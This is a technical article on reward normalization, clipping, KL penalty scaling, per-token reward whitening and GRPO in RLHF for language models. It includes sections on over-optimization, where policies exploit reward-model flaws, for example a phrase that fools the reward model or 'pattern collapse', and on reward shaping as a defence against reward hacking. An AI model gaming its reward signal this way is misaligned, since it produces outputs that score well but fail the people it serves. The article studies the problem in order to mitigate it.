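Yin, Yang and colleagues reported in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (January 2025) that most open-source PPO code for language models standardizes each score with the mean and standard deviation from a calibration dataset. They cite OpenRLHF, the library they built on. This is a fixed z-score, but its statistics can come from responses the starting policy did not write. If the calibration set is the reward model's preference training data, its responses may come from many models, and the starting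 policy's standardized scores need not average 0. Defaults change between versions, so comparing two runs requires knowing which responses supplied the statistics.

### A penalty that does not move with the scores

Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change which response is best. But the constant matters when some responses, such as those that never finish, get a reward that doesn't come from the reward model.

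Huang and colleagues trained their reward models only on the score at the end-of-text token, which marks the end of a response. The outputs at other tokens have no defined meaning and are almost always negative. A summary that reaches the 53-token limit without ending has no valid score, so Huang and colleagues give it a constant score of −1. They suspect that Stiennon and colleagues did the same. The constant also encourages the policy to finish summaries within the limit.

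How strong this penalty is depends on where the other scores lie. Huang and colleagues list the mean and standard deviation of the scores on the validation summaries, averaged over four seeds, from which the distance to −1 follows:

| Reward model | Mean | Standard deviation | Deviations from the mean down to −1 | The same with a mean of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2.11 | 1.66 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 2.8B | 0.93 | 1.36 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
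| 6.9B | 4.78 | 1.91 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about 0.1 percent of the 6.9B model's scores fall below −1 with the listed mean, so an unfinished summary scores lower than almost any finished one. With a mean of 0, about 30 percent fall below −1. For the 1B model, changing the mean from its listed value to 0 raises the share from 3 to 27 percent.

Huang and colleagues centred their reward models before running PPO, so the last column is probably closer to what their policies faced. They don't state whether they computed the listed means before or after centring, but before seems more likely. If the references averaged 0 for every seed, the averages for the validation summaries should also be similar across seeds, yet they varied with a standard deviation of 0.9 to 2.4, depending on the size. The paper also prints reference summaries for several posts with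 scores from a 6.9B reward model, and four of them score −1.7, 1.3, 0.1 and 2.4. Their average is 0.6, far below 4.8. This remains an inference, because four examples are weak evidence and the validation set also contains summaries written by models.

The effect on training is simple to write down. Suppose the policy's finished summaries of some post average a score of $s$, and it finishes with probability $q$. Its expected score is

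$$q\,s - (1-q)$$

Raising $q$ by one percentage point adds $0.01\,(s+1)$ to the expected reward. If a shift $b$ applies to every finished summary but not to the constant, it no longer cancels, and the gain becomes $0.01\,(s+b+1)$. If $s+b$ is below −1, the policy gets more reward by not finishing.

This happens in the printed examples. For a post about someone who has developed feelings for a friend, the summary from the 1B starting model scores −3.4 and the human reference −1.7, so an unfinished summary, which scores −1, would beat both. Three of seven printed summaries from starting models score below −1. After PPO, the summaries for the same posts all score above 1.3, so a finished summary clearly scores higher than an unfinished one by then. Any perverse incentive would be strongest early in training and on posts where scores are low. It did no lasting damage here, since Huang and colleagues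 report that their final models always learned to end their summaries. The starting models had also learned to do this, and the KL penalty discourages unlearning it.

Whether a penalty for unfinished responses is applied before or after normalization can matter as much as the choice of formula. With a fixed z-score based on the 6.9B figures, a penalty of −1 becomes −3.0 if it is applied before normalization and stays at −1 if it is applied after. A programmer can define the penalty relative to the scores, for example as two standard deviations below the starting model's average, or at least log how many finished responses score below it.

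Centring the final score also leaves the value model's predictions uncentred. In one printed example, a 1B reward model outputs between about −4 and −7 for most tokens of a summary and 0.65 at the end. A value model that starts as a copy of such a reward model predicts around −5 for most of a summary worth 0.65. Adding a constant to every output cannot correct both these predictions and the one at the end. PPO-max avoids part of this problem by training the value model for a while before updating the policy.

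### Clipping scores in a 7B chat model

Zheng and colleagues tested these operations on a 7-billion-parameter chat model, which they trained on 20,000 requests for help and 8,000 harmful requests. For efficiency, they ran most comparisons on part of their Chinese data and stopped once they could compare the methods.

When Zheng and colleagues trained a policy with plain PPO, the loss converged and the reward rose, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the responses better. The policy had learned patterns that the reward model overrated. Its responses became longer and more predictable, it drifted far from the starting model, and the distribution of scores grew a long tail. Zheng and colleagues call this pattern collapse, and they detected it by tracking response length, predictability and KL divergence, because the loss and reward curves did not reveal it.

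They first divided the scores by a running standard deviation without subtracting a mean, as the robot-control code does. This scaling did not visibly change the training curves or prevent the collapse.

They then subtracted the mean, divided by the standard deviation, and clipped the result to between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. This made training more stable than plain PPO. Early in training, the curves were similar for every value of $\delta$. Later, policies trained with larger values of $\delta$ moved further from the starting model and reached higher rewards, but higher rewards did not imply better human ratings. With $\delta = 0.3$, training was stable at first, but length, KL divergence and the other measures kept rising, and Zheng and colleagues expect the collapse to occur with longer training.

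If the normalized scores follow a normal distribution, clipping them at ±0.3 sets about 76 percent of them to exactly 0.3 or −0.3. This is close to the sign rule for Atari games, except that it separates scores at their average instead of at zero.

Even this clip only delayed the collapse, probably because its ceiling moves. Suppose the starting scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the clip is at 2, and the policy improves until its scores average 3 with the same spread.

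| Statistics | Ceiling in raw points | Share of current responses at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the start | 2.0 | 84% |
| Running, half the scores from each stage | 5.1 | 2% |
| Current batch | 5.0 | 2% |

With fixed statistics, most responses now get the same reward, so the policy gains little by raising its scores further, and the KL penalty pulls it back. When the statistics are updated as the policy changes, the clip still limits how much one outlier can influence an update, but not how far the scores can climb. Zheng and colleagues did not compare fixed with moving statistics, so their results don't test this explanation.

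They found that normalizing and tightly clipping the advantages had a similar effect to clipping the scores, but combining the operations did not make training more stable. When they also clipped the value model's loss, the changes to the advantages and to the value model conflicted. Only two configurations in that comparison converged: reward scaling with value clipping, and normalizing and clipping only the rewards and advantages. They advise against mixing these tricks and prefer to adjust the rewards.

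They credit the KL penalty with making long training possible, and with it PPO-max ran stably for 10,000 steps. On English prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, human raters preferred the trained model's answer in 62 percent of comparisons and the starting model's in 5 percent. For requests for help, the figures were 44 and 30 percent. These comparisons test the whole recipe, including a value model trained in advance and a small buffer of past data, so they can't isolate the effect of normalization.

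The evidence on individual tricks is weaker still. Zheng and colleagues present it as training curves and report no repeated runs for each setting. RLHF runs can vary a lot between seeds. In Huang and colleagues' reproduction, two of the four 1B runs drifted much further than the others. These two reached higher rewards, but GPT-3.5 rarely preferred their final summaries to the references. The runs used the reference shift, so centring the scores does not reliably prevent over-optimization.

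### Why scaling alone did so little

Zheng and colleagues note that their result contradicts that of Engstrom and colleagues, who found that reward scaling significantly helped robot-control agents. Zheng's group concludes only that language models need tighter constraints, but several differences between the two settings make the result unsurprising.

Rewards in robot tasks can be in the thousands or millions, and a single return can sum hundreds of them. Reward-model scores start on a moderate scale because the training loss relates the difference between two scores to how often people prefer one answer to the other. Huang and colleagues' scores had standard deviations between 1.4 and 1.9, so dividing the scores by their standard deviation would have changed them by less than a factor of 2.

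The value model also has a better starting point in RLHF. On robot tasks, scaling seems to help largely because the value model's outputs start near zero and it has to predict large returns. Zheng and colleagues initialized their value model from the reward model, which at least puts its outputs on the scale of the scores. PPO converged to similar results when they initialized it from the language model instead.

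RLHF also fails differently from control. In a robot simulator, the reward is what the researchers want, so anything that helps the agent collect more of it is progress. In RLHF, the score is an imperfect prediction of what people want, and plain PPO was already very good at raising it. Dividing the scores by a positive number doesn't change how they rank responses, so a bad response that fools the reward model still ranks above a good one. Dividing can change the balance between the score and the KL penalty, but a factor of less than 2 may be too small to stop the drift.

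Zheng and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately. Their result supports the narrow conclusion that scaling well-behaved scores won't fix over-optimization. It provides little evidence about reward models whose scores run into the hundreds, where scaling might still help the value model.

### Ceilings as a defence against over-optimization

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) varied the KL coefficient and a cap on the reward in PPO experiments. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward-model score but increased the win rate, and lowering the cap had a similar effect. This agrees with Zheng and colleagues' observation that looser clips raised rewards without improving responses.

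A cap, like any other clipping, can change which policy ranks highest. Suppose policy A always scores 1, while policy B scores 4 on half of its responses and −1 on the rest. B has the higher average, 1.5 to 1. With a cap of 2, B's average falls to 0.5 and A ranks higher. This is an improvement if the scores of 4 come from a phrase that fools the reward model, because the cap reduces the incentive to use that phrase. If they come from excellent answers, the cap discards useful information. Because the cap lowers high scores in both cases, it works best when the reward model is least reliable at the top of its range.

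It is also unclear whether the cap does anything that a stronger KL penalty wouldn't. Both limit how far the policy moves to raise the score, and the score and the win rate moved in the same direction in the two experiments. Comparing capped and uncapped policies that are equally far from the reference model would show whether the cap improves responses or only stops the policy earlier.

The policy earns no extra reward for improving beyond a hard cap, whereas an S-shaped function reduces the extra reward gradually. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* compared several S-shaped functions and found that versions centred on the reference model's score consistently had higher win rates than uncentred ones. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so its centred scores begin near zero, where these functions are steepest and the policy learns fastest.

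Shifting the scores also matters before applying the logistic function $\sigma(r) = 1/(1+e^{-r})$, because its slope depends on the score. The slope is 0.25 at a score of 0. At 4.78, the average for Huang and colleagues' 6.9B reward model before centring, it is 0.008, about 30 times smaller. Without centring, the same gap between two responses would therefore produce almost no difference in reward. If the code subtracts the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, the logistic function returns the Bradley–Terry probability that people prefer the response to that answer.

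Not every saturating function helped. One that rose slowly at first and then flattened abruptly led to lower win rates early in training and reward hacking later. A function that is flat where the policy starts wastes the early part of training, and an upper bound alone evidently did not prevent reward hacking.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists bounded and centred rewards with diminishing returns among the defences against reward hacking. It adds that reshaping rewards fails under very aggressive optimization and that reducing optimization pressure does not fix an unreliable reward signal, so it recommends combining reshaped rewards with limits on how far the policy may drift. PPO-max had already combined clipping with a KL penalty in 2023, after clipping alone had only delayed the collapse.

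### A score for each part of a response

If each response gets one score, adding a constant to the scores does not change how responses rank, unless another value in the code stays fixed. When a response gets several scores that are summed, the constant is added once per score, which favors longer or shorter responses depending on its sign. Adding a constant to the reward at every step has the same effect on episode length in control tasks.

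Yin and colleagues trained reward models that score segments of text. Their code starts a new segment wherever the language model is unsure which token comes next, so a segment is often a phrase. The reward model learns from comparisons of whole responses, scoring each response by the average of its segment rewards. PPO then maximizes the sum of the segment rewards. If raw segment rewards are positive on average, adding segments raises the sum even when the average stays the same.

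The ordinary mean and standard deviation don't suit such rewards, because typical rewards depend on the position in the response. Opening phrases such as greetings carry little information and tend to get low rewards. Yin and colleagues therefore made the statistics depend on the relative position $p = t/T$ of segment $t$ in a response of $T$ segments:

$$\text{Mean}(p) = w_\mu \ln p + b_\mu, \qquad \text{Std}(p) = w_\sigma \ln p + b_\sigma$$

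They scored 60,000 examples from a preference dataset, computed the mean and standard deviation at each position, and fitted the four coefficients by regression. The code subtracts the mean for a segment's position from its reward and divides the result by the standard deviation for that position. At the end of a response, $\ln p = 0$, so only the constants $b_\mu$ and $b_\sigma$ remain. The code then divides each segment's reward equally among its tokens.

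Suppose $w_\mu = 0.5$, $b_\mu = 1$ and the standard deviation is 1 everywhere. The mean for the first segment of a 20-segment response is then $1 + 0.5\ln 0.05 = -0.5$, so a typical greeting with a reward of −0.5 is normalized to 0. With a single mean for all positions, here about 0.5, the same greeting is normalized to −1. According to Yin and colleagues, such negative rewards discourage the policy from writing greetings and produce an "impolite LM."

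They compared four treatments of the segment rewards by training Phi3-mini Instruct, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, and having another language model judge the results on three benchmarks. The metrics were a length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a win rate on Arena-Hard, and a score out of 10 on MT-Bench.

| Normalization of segment rewards | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | Characters per response on AlpacaEval |
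|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.64% | 29.9% | 7.25 | 2,446 |
| One mean and deviation for all segments | 17.34% | 31.3% | 7.14 | 2,420 |
| Mean and deviation of the last segments | 20.30% | 29.2% | 7.10 | 2,551 |
| Position-dependent | 31.05% | 34.0% | 7.65 | 2,257 |

The untrained model scored 18.89 percent on AlpacaEval, and ordinary PPO with one score per response reached 27.05 percent. Segment rewards were worse than ordinary PPO on that benchmark unless the normalization depended on position. Position-dependent normalization beat the next-best normalization by 11 points, which is a large gap, but the comparison covers one small model and the table gives no variation between runs. The comparison also doesn't show whether normalizing a single score per response helps, because Yin and colleagues did not test their ordinary PPO baseline without normalization.

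Their explanation about greetings is probably incomplete. Suppose the policy in the example drops the greeting and leaves the rest unchanged. With a single mean, the sum of the normalized rewards rises by 1.0. With position-dependent means, the greeting's normalized reward was 0, but every later segment moves to a slightly earlier relative position, where the code subtracts a little less, so the sum rises by 1.01. Without discounting, the incentive to drop the greeting is almost the same with either method.

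The subtraction does change when the rewards arrive. The advantage estimator gives the most weight to the rewards that soon follow a token and relies on the value model for the rest, so a reward of −1 right after a greeting can push the policy away from the greeting before the value model has learned that later rewards offset it. Unlike the subtraction, dividing by a standard deviation that varies with position changes the target, because it makes a point of reward worth more in some parts of a response than in others. Yin and colleagues didn't test the two operations separately, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from steadier learning and how much from a different objective.

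## Per-token reward whitening and the strength of the KL penalty

Dividing a reward model's scores by a positive number doesn't change how responses to a prompt rank, but the reward in RLHF also includes a KL penalty on every token. Ziegler and colleagues' original method and PPO-max both normalize the score before subtracting the penalty, so dividing by a number greater than one shrinks the score but not the penalty.

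### Dividing the score multiplies β

Let $R$ be the raw score of a response and $K$ the sum over its tokens of $\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$. Without normalization the response earns $R - \beta K$. If the code divides the score by $\sigma$ before subtracting the penalty, the response earns

$$\frac{R}{\sigma} - \beta K = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(R - \beta\sigma K\right)$$

The factor in front of the bracket doesn't affect which policy is best, and advantage whitening or Adam removes most of its effect on the updates. Inside the bracket, the score is in its original units and the KL coefficient is $\beta\sigma$. With $\beta = 0.05$ and $\sigma = 1.9$, the code behaves as if it trained on raw scores with a KL coefficient of 0.095. Subtracting a mean from the score doesn't change this coefficient.

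The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets how much the policy can shift probability for each point of score. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by $e^{d/\beta}$, where $d$ is the gap between their scores. For a gap of 1, this factor is about 500 million at $\beta = 0.05$ and about 37,000 at $\beta = 0.095$. PPO usually stops far short of this optimum, but the coefficient still determines where the penalty starts to outweigh further gains in score.

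The size of the effect depends on the reward model and on the type of normalization. Lambert describes a version that bounds the scores between 0 and 1, which means dividing by their whole range. The table applies both methods to the three reward models that Huang and colleagues trained on Reddit summaries, using the standard deviations and extremes of their validation scores, averaged over four seeds:

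| Reward model | Standard deviation | β = 0.05 acts as | Range | β = 0.05 acts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1.66 | 0.083 | 13.7 | 0.69 |
| 2.8B | 1.36 | 0.068 | 11.0 | 0.55 |
| 6.9B | 1.91 | 0.096 | 14.8 | 0.74 |

Huang and colleagues only shifted their scores, which left the effective strength of their KL coefficient, 0.05, unchanged. Using the same coefficient in code that maps scores to between 0 and 1 would make the KL penalty 11 to 15 times stronger.

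Published values of β therefore mean little without the scale of the scores. OpenAI's researchers found that 0.01 to 0.02 worked best for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that preceded ChatGPT, but this result is specific to their reward model and their treatment of its scores. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used a fixed 0.05 without normalizing rewards, and found that runs with larger reward models, of 70 billion parameters, did better with 0.0325. The larger models' scores may have been more reliable, which would justify a looser penalty, or they may have had a spread about a third smaller, in which case lowering β only kept the same balance between reward and penalty. A lower best β is not by itself evidence of a better reward model.

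The blog post *ppo norm* (2023) uses the same algebra to argue that score normalization is unnecessary, since adjusting β has the same effect. This is correct as long as $\sigma$ is constant. Normalizing scores to a standard deviation of 1 can still be convenient when the reward model changes often, because it at least keeps β in the same units.

### When the divisor moves

If $\sigma$ is computed from the current batch, the effective coefficient $\beta\sigma_B$ changes during training even when $\beta$ is fixed. Suppose the scores in a batch have a standard deviation of 1.9 at the start, and the policy later settles on a narrow style whose scores have a standard deviation of only 0.5. With $\beta = 0.05$, the effective coefficient falls from 0.095 to 0.025. The remaining differences between scores, which may be mostly reward-model noise, then count almost four times as much relative to the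 KL penalty.

The drift can also go the other way. Zheng and colleagues saw the distribution of scores develop a long tail as their policy collapsed. A long tail raises the standard deviation, which would strengthen the KL penalty. The direction depends on how the policy fails, so batch statistics are a poor safeguard.

The arbitrary offsets between prompts also increase the divisor $\sigma_B$, which strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward differences the policy can act on.

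Ziegler and colleagues had another reason to distrust a fixed coefficient. Runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at very different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore adjusted β after each update to reach a target KL divergence:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\ -0.2,\ 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

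β rises when the policy is too far from the reference and falls when it is too close. This adjustment also corrects for the scale of the scores, because KL divergence doesn't depend on the units of the reward. The limits on $e_t$ let β change by at most 2 percent per update. If dividing by 1.9 has made the penalty too strong, lowering β by that factor takes at least 32 updates. Ziegler and colleagues' runs on text style had about 1,950 updates, so the correction takes up a small part of training.

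The KL target applies to a whole response, so it needs to be chosen with response length in mind. A 2023 post by Huang and colleagues on the original code lists a target of 6 for 24-token continuations, or 0.25 per token. For 500-token answers, the same target allows only 0.012 per token, about 20 times stricter.

Lambert and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* both report that most recent code uses a fixed coefficient. However, the problem that the controller addressed still exists. Huang and colleagues fixed β at 0.05 in their two over-optimized 1B runs, which reached KL divergences of around 50 and 85. The resulting penalties were only about 2.5 and 4.3 points per summary, less than the runs gained in score. A controller would have raised β in both runs, although that only limits the damage a flawed reward model can do.

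### Whitening the whole token stream

Ziegler and colleagues' code normalizes again after combining the KL penalty with the score. By then, each token's reward is its KL penalty, plus the score for the last token. The code applies *per-token reward whitening*, which computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of all token rewards in a minibatch, subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, and adds the mean back.

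In the last step, the code adds the mean back when the confusingly named `shift_mean` option is false, which is the setting for rewards. Huang and colleagues say in both of their write-ups that this happens when `shift_mean` is true, so anyone who copies the function should go by the code.

For a single token reward $r$, the result is

$$\tilde r = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma} + \mu = \frac{r}{\sigma} + \mu\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right)$$

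Dividing per-token rewards by their standard deviation scales the score and the KL penalty equally, so unlike score normalization it doesn't change the effective β. Whitening also adds a constant to every token's reward, which makes the total reward depend on the length of the response.

Suppose a 50-token response gets a score of 4.5 on its last token and a KL penalty of −0.01 on each of the other 49. The score matches an example from Huang and colleagues. For simplicity, suppose this response is the whole minibatch. The mean reward is then $\mu = 0.080$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma = 0.63$, so the constant is −0.047.

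| Token | Before | After dividing by σ | After whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the first 49 | −0.01 | −0.016 | −0.063 |
| Last | 4.5 | 7.13 | 7.08 |
| Total | 4.01 | 6.35 | 4.01 |

Whitening does not change the total for a given summary, because the mean is added back, but each extra token now lowers the total by 0.063 instead of 0.016 on the same scale. In raw points, the constant subtracts about 0.03 from the reward of every token, three times the KL penalty of 0.01. A summary that is 10 tokens longer needs a score 0.3 points higher to make up for the constant. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.3 means that 57 percent of people prefer the longer summary, so the constant can outweigh a modest but real improvement.

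Whitening can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a minibatch contains two responses, and ignore the KL penalty:

| Response | Tokens | Raw score | Total after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 | 3.0 | 3.96 |
| Long | 50 | 3.5 | 2.54 |

The reward model scores the long response higher by half a point, but after whitening the short one leads by 1.4.

### Towards score per token

The size of the charge follows from the same formula. Let $S_i$ be the total reward of response $i$ and $T_i$ its length, and let $\bar S$ and $\bar T$ be their averages over the minibatch. The mean token reward is $\mu = \bar S/\bar T$. Adding up the whitened rewards and multiplying by $\sigma$ to return to raw points gives

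$$\sigma \tilde S_i = S_i - (1-\sigma)\,\bar S\,\frac{T_i}{\bar T}$$

A response of average length pays a fraction $1-\sigma$ of the average reward, and a response twice as long pays double that.

Since only one token in each response carries the score, $\sigma$ is roughly the typical size of a score divided by the square root of the response length, so it shrinks as responses get longer. With a score of 4.5 at the end of 500 tokens, $\sigma$ is 0.20, and a response of average length loses 80 percent of the average reward.

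When $\sigma$ is close to 0, training pushes the policy in the direction that increases the average score per token, $\bar S/\bar T$, because the gradient of this ratio is proportional to $\nabla\bar S - (\bar S/\bar T)\nabla\bar T$. A reward designed as a score per response then acts much like a score per token.

Adding the mean back only partly fixes the problem. If the code left the mean out, the factor $1-\sigma$ would become 1 and all of $\bar S\,T_i/\bar T$ would be subtracted. In the 50-token example, the constant would be −0.127 instead of −0.047. Dividing by $\sigma$ without subtracting anything, as the robot-control code does, avoids the constant.

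The constant isn't always negative. It changes sign when $\mu$ changes sign and again when $\sigma$ passes 1. The table shows how this could play out for 30-token summaries whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.9, again without the KL penalty:

| Average score | Mean μ | Standard deviation σ | Constant per token | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.10 | 0.64 | +0.056 | longer summaries |
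| 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 | neither |
| 3 | +0.10 | 0.64 | −0.056 | shorter summaries |
| 6 | +0.20 | 1.13 | +0.023 | longer summaries |

A policy whose average score rises from −3 to 3 would first be rewarded for extra tokens and later penalized for them. If the scores rose well past the square root of the length, about 5.5 here, it would be rewarded for them again. Shifting all scores by a constant is harmless on its own, but it can change whether extra tokens are rewarded or penalized because it changes $\mu$.

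### Fixed lengths and padding

Adding a constant to every token's reward has no effect if all responses have the same number of tokens. Huang and colleagues note in their 2023 post that OpenAI's original code always sampled a fixed number of tokens (24 in the style tasks), continuing even after an end-of-text token, so whitening added the same total to every response. The statistics were also stable, because a batch of 1,024 responses contained about 24,600 tokens. Whitening was therefore close to harmless in the setting it was written for.

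In the 2024 reproduction on Reddit summaries, Huang and colleagues still sampled 53 tokens for every post but cut the summary at the end-of-text token and filled the rest with padding. Real lengths now varied. Whether whitening then favours short summaries depends on how the code treats the padding:

- If padding counts as part of the reward stream throughout, every response receives 53 constants and the length pressure disappears, at least without discounting. A short summary pays the charge on its padding instead.
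- If the code ignores padding both when it computes the statistics and when it adds up rewards, the formulas above apply as they stand.
- If padding enters the statistics but not the returns, the charge is larger. Take a 25-token summary with a score of 4.5 and no KL penalty. The charge is 0.021 raw points per token when the statistics cover only the 25 real tokens, and 0.033 when they also cover 28 zeros.

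The whitening function that Huang and colleagues print has no mask for padding. A version from Hugging Face's TRL library, reproduced in *ppo norm*, has one but uses it only to compute the mean and standard deviation. The function still transforms every entry, so a padding reward of 0 becomes the constant. Padding tokens keep that reward unless later code resets it to 0 or skips them. A practitioner can check by printing the rewards of one short response right before the code computes advantages.

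### Whether the value model can absorb the constant

*ppo norm* argues that reward whitening changes nothing essential. If every token reward becomes $w r_t + b$, the return becomes $w G_t + b'$. If the value model learns the same transformation, its predictions become $w V + b'$. The advantage is the return minus the predicted value, so $b'$ cancels and the advantage is multiplied by $w$. Advantage whitening then removes this factor.

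The argument holds for responses of fixed length but breaks down when length varies, an issue the post raises in a footnote. Without discounting, $b'$ equals $b$ times the number of remaining tokens, including the current one. According to the post, the value model should learn roughly how long the response will be. But its input is only the text so far, so it can at best predict the average remaining length. The difference between the actual and the predicted length stays in the advantage.

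Suppose the constant is −0.047 and, at some point in a summary, the value model expects 20 more tokens. If the policy ends the summary there, it avoids 20 of these penalties, and the advantage of the end-of-text token rises by 0.94. If it starts a digression that adds 20 tokens to the expected length, the tokens that started it lose about as much advantage. The value model's estimate reduces the noise around this incentive to write shorter summaries but can't remove the incentive, because the policy's own choices determine the length.

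Advantage whitening doesn't help either. The length penalty makes the advantage of stopping higher than that of continuing, and whitening subtracts the same number from every advantage, so stopping still has the higher one.

The post's argument doesn't have this problem for score normalization, because $b$ is added once per response and the value model can learn it without predicting the length.

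### The ablation on Reddit summaries

Huang and colleagues trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with and without reward whitening. GPT-3.5 judged the summaries against human-written references. With whitening, the summaries were shorter and won less often. Among summaries of similar length relative to the reference, the two versions performed about equally well. Huang and colleagues plot these results but give no table of win rates or lengths.

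The derivation predicts shorter summaries under these conditions, if the code kept padding out of the returns. Most of the PPO summaries that Huang and colleagues print score between 1 and 5. At about 30 tokens per summary, the per-token rewards then have a positive mean and a standard deviation below 1, so each token is penalized. At an average score of 3, the penalty is about 0.036 raw points per token, so cutting 10 tokens helps as much as raising the score by 0.36 points, which seems large enough to matter.

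Slower learning could also explain this result. PPO made summaries longer than those of the starting model, so anything that slowed PPO down would leave them shorter. Whitening could do this through the value model, which starts as a copy of the reward model and so predicts on the scale of the raw scores, while the returns it has to predict are on the whitened scale. Value clipping also limits each prediction to a move of 0.2 per update, which is only 0.13 raw points if $\sigma$ is 0.63. A value model that adapts slowly makes the advantages noisier, which may slow the policy's improvement even without a length penalty.

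Comparing how far the two versions moved from the starting model would help distinguish these explanations. If the whitened policies drifted as far as the others but wrote shorter summaries, a length penalty is more likely. A third version that divides by $\sigma$ without subtracting the mean or adding it back would be a more direct test, because it changes the scale without adding a constant to each token's reward.

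The lower win rate is also hard to interpret, because win rates rose with length and Huang and colleagues could not tell whether longer summaries were better or GPT-3.5 merely preferred them. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found a similar link in other RLHF settings. It grouped responses by length, in 20-token ranges, and measured how much PPO raised the reward within each group. These gains were substantially smaller than the overall gains, so much of the improvement came from longer responses. PPO with a reward based only on length did about as well in simulated preference comparisons as PPO with a reward model.

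If reward models and automatic judges both favor longer summaries that much, a length penalty will lower the win rate even if it doesn't make any summary worse for its length. The equal performance at equal length suggests this, so whitening may have controlled length by accident. An explicit per-token penalty would be a better way to get shorter responses, since the penalty from whitening varies with the average score and can change sign.

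### A value model in whitened units

A value model trained on whitened rewards learns to predict whitened returns. This doesn't matter during PPO, where rewards and predictions use the same units, but it matters when the value model is reused for *decoding*, or generating text with the trained model. A search can use the value model to estimate how good a partial answer is likely to become and drop poor ones early. It may then compare these estimates with reward-model scores for finished answers, which are in different units.

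For the 50-token response above, correct predictions at three points in the text would be:

| Tokens still to come | Raw return | Whitened return |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.01 | 4.01 |
| 25 | 4.26 | 5.58 |
| 1 | 4.50 | 7.08 |

As the response progresses, the value hardly changes on the raw scale but rises by 3 points on the whitened scale, although the response is no better than expected. A search that uses the whitened value to compare partial answers at different stages would favour the ones closest to the end. If it also scores finished answers with the raw reward model, the score drops from 7.08 one token before the end to 4.5 for the finished answer, so the search would penalise finishing.

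Converting the predictions back requires $\mu$, $\sigma$ and the expected number of remaining tokens:

$$V = \sigma\left(\tilde V - n\,\mu\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{\sigma}\right)\right)$$

where $\tilde V$ is the whitened prediction and $n$ the expected remaining length. The code computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for each minibatch and normally discards them, so even this conversion is approximate unless someone has logged them during training. Comparing partial answers at the same position is safer, because the errors are similar if the answers have similar expected lengths. For a value model meant for reuse, it is simpler to leave reward whitening off.

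### What current libraries do

Reward whitening is now an option that is usually off. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation for TRL lists defaults of false for `whiten_rewards` and 0.05 for the KL coefficient. TRL now keeps its PPO code in an experimental module. Swift, another training framework, has the same two defaults. verl subtracts the KL penalty from the token scores and whitens only the advantages, masking out padding. It supports both a fixed KL coefficient and Ziegler and colleagues' adaptive controller. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* also left the step-level rewards unwhitened.

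PPO can work without reward whitening. Hugging Face benchmarked a 1B model on Reddit summaries, using a command that doesn't turn whitening on. GPT-4o mini preferred the trained model's summaries in 64.7 percent of comparisons, compared with 33.0 percent for the starting model's. The benchmark had no matching run with whitening, so it doesn't show which setting is better.

The same documentation calls `objective/rlhf_reward`, the score minus the KL penalty, the ultimate objective of training and advises users to check that it keeps rising. By that definition, the metric is in raw units, so with whitening on, training maximizes something else. The metric wouldn't show a per-token penalty introduced by whitening, but average response length would, so it is worth logging next to the reward.

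Lambert lists reward whitening and advantage whitening together as steps that improve stability. They may well have similar effects on stability, but only reward whitening can turn a per-response score into something closer to a per-token score.

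## Normalizing rewards among answers to the same prompt

When a program can check an answer, as with many maths problems, trainers often do without a value model. They sample several answers to each prompt and compare each answer's reward with the others. The best-known method of this kind is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). As Bay and Yearick (2026) recount in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, it came out of work on mathematical reasoning and became popular through DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. For each prompt, GRPO does the following:

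1. Sample $G$ answers from the current policy, often 8 or 16.
2. Give each answer a reward $r_i$.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward $\mu$ and divide by its standard deviation $\sigma$, so that $\hat A_i = (r_i - \mu)/\sigma$.
4. Use $\hat A_i$ as the advantage of every token in answer $i$, in PPO's clipped loss with a KL penalty added.

The group mean replaces the value model's prediction as the baseline. If the rewards come from a reward model, subtracting the mean also removes that model's arbitrary offset for the prompt.

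GRPO puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward, so the penalty is not divided by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the rewards for a prompt's answers, when the advantages are. Relative to the unnormalized rewards, the coefficient $\beta$ therefore acts like $\beta\sigma$, as an entropy coefficient does under advantage whitening, but with a different $\sigma$ for each prompt. When the answers' rewards hardly differ, the KL penalty is weak relative to those differences.

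### Eight answers, right or wrong

Suppose $G = 8$, right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and $k$ of the eight are right. The mean is $k/8$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(8-k)}/8$. The advantages are:

| Right answers | σ | Right, divided | Wrong, divided | Right, mean only | Wrong, mean only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
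| 4 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 7 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 | −0.875 |

Some implementations compute the standard deviation with $G-1$ instead of $G$. This multiplies every normalized advantage by 0.94 and doesn't change their relative sizes.

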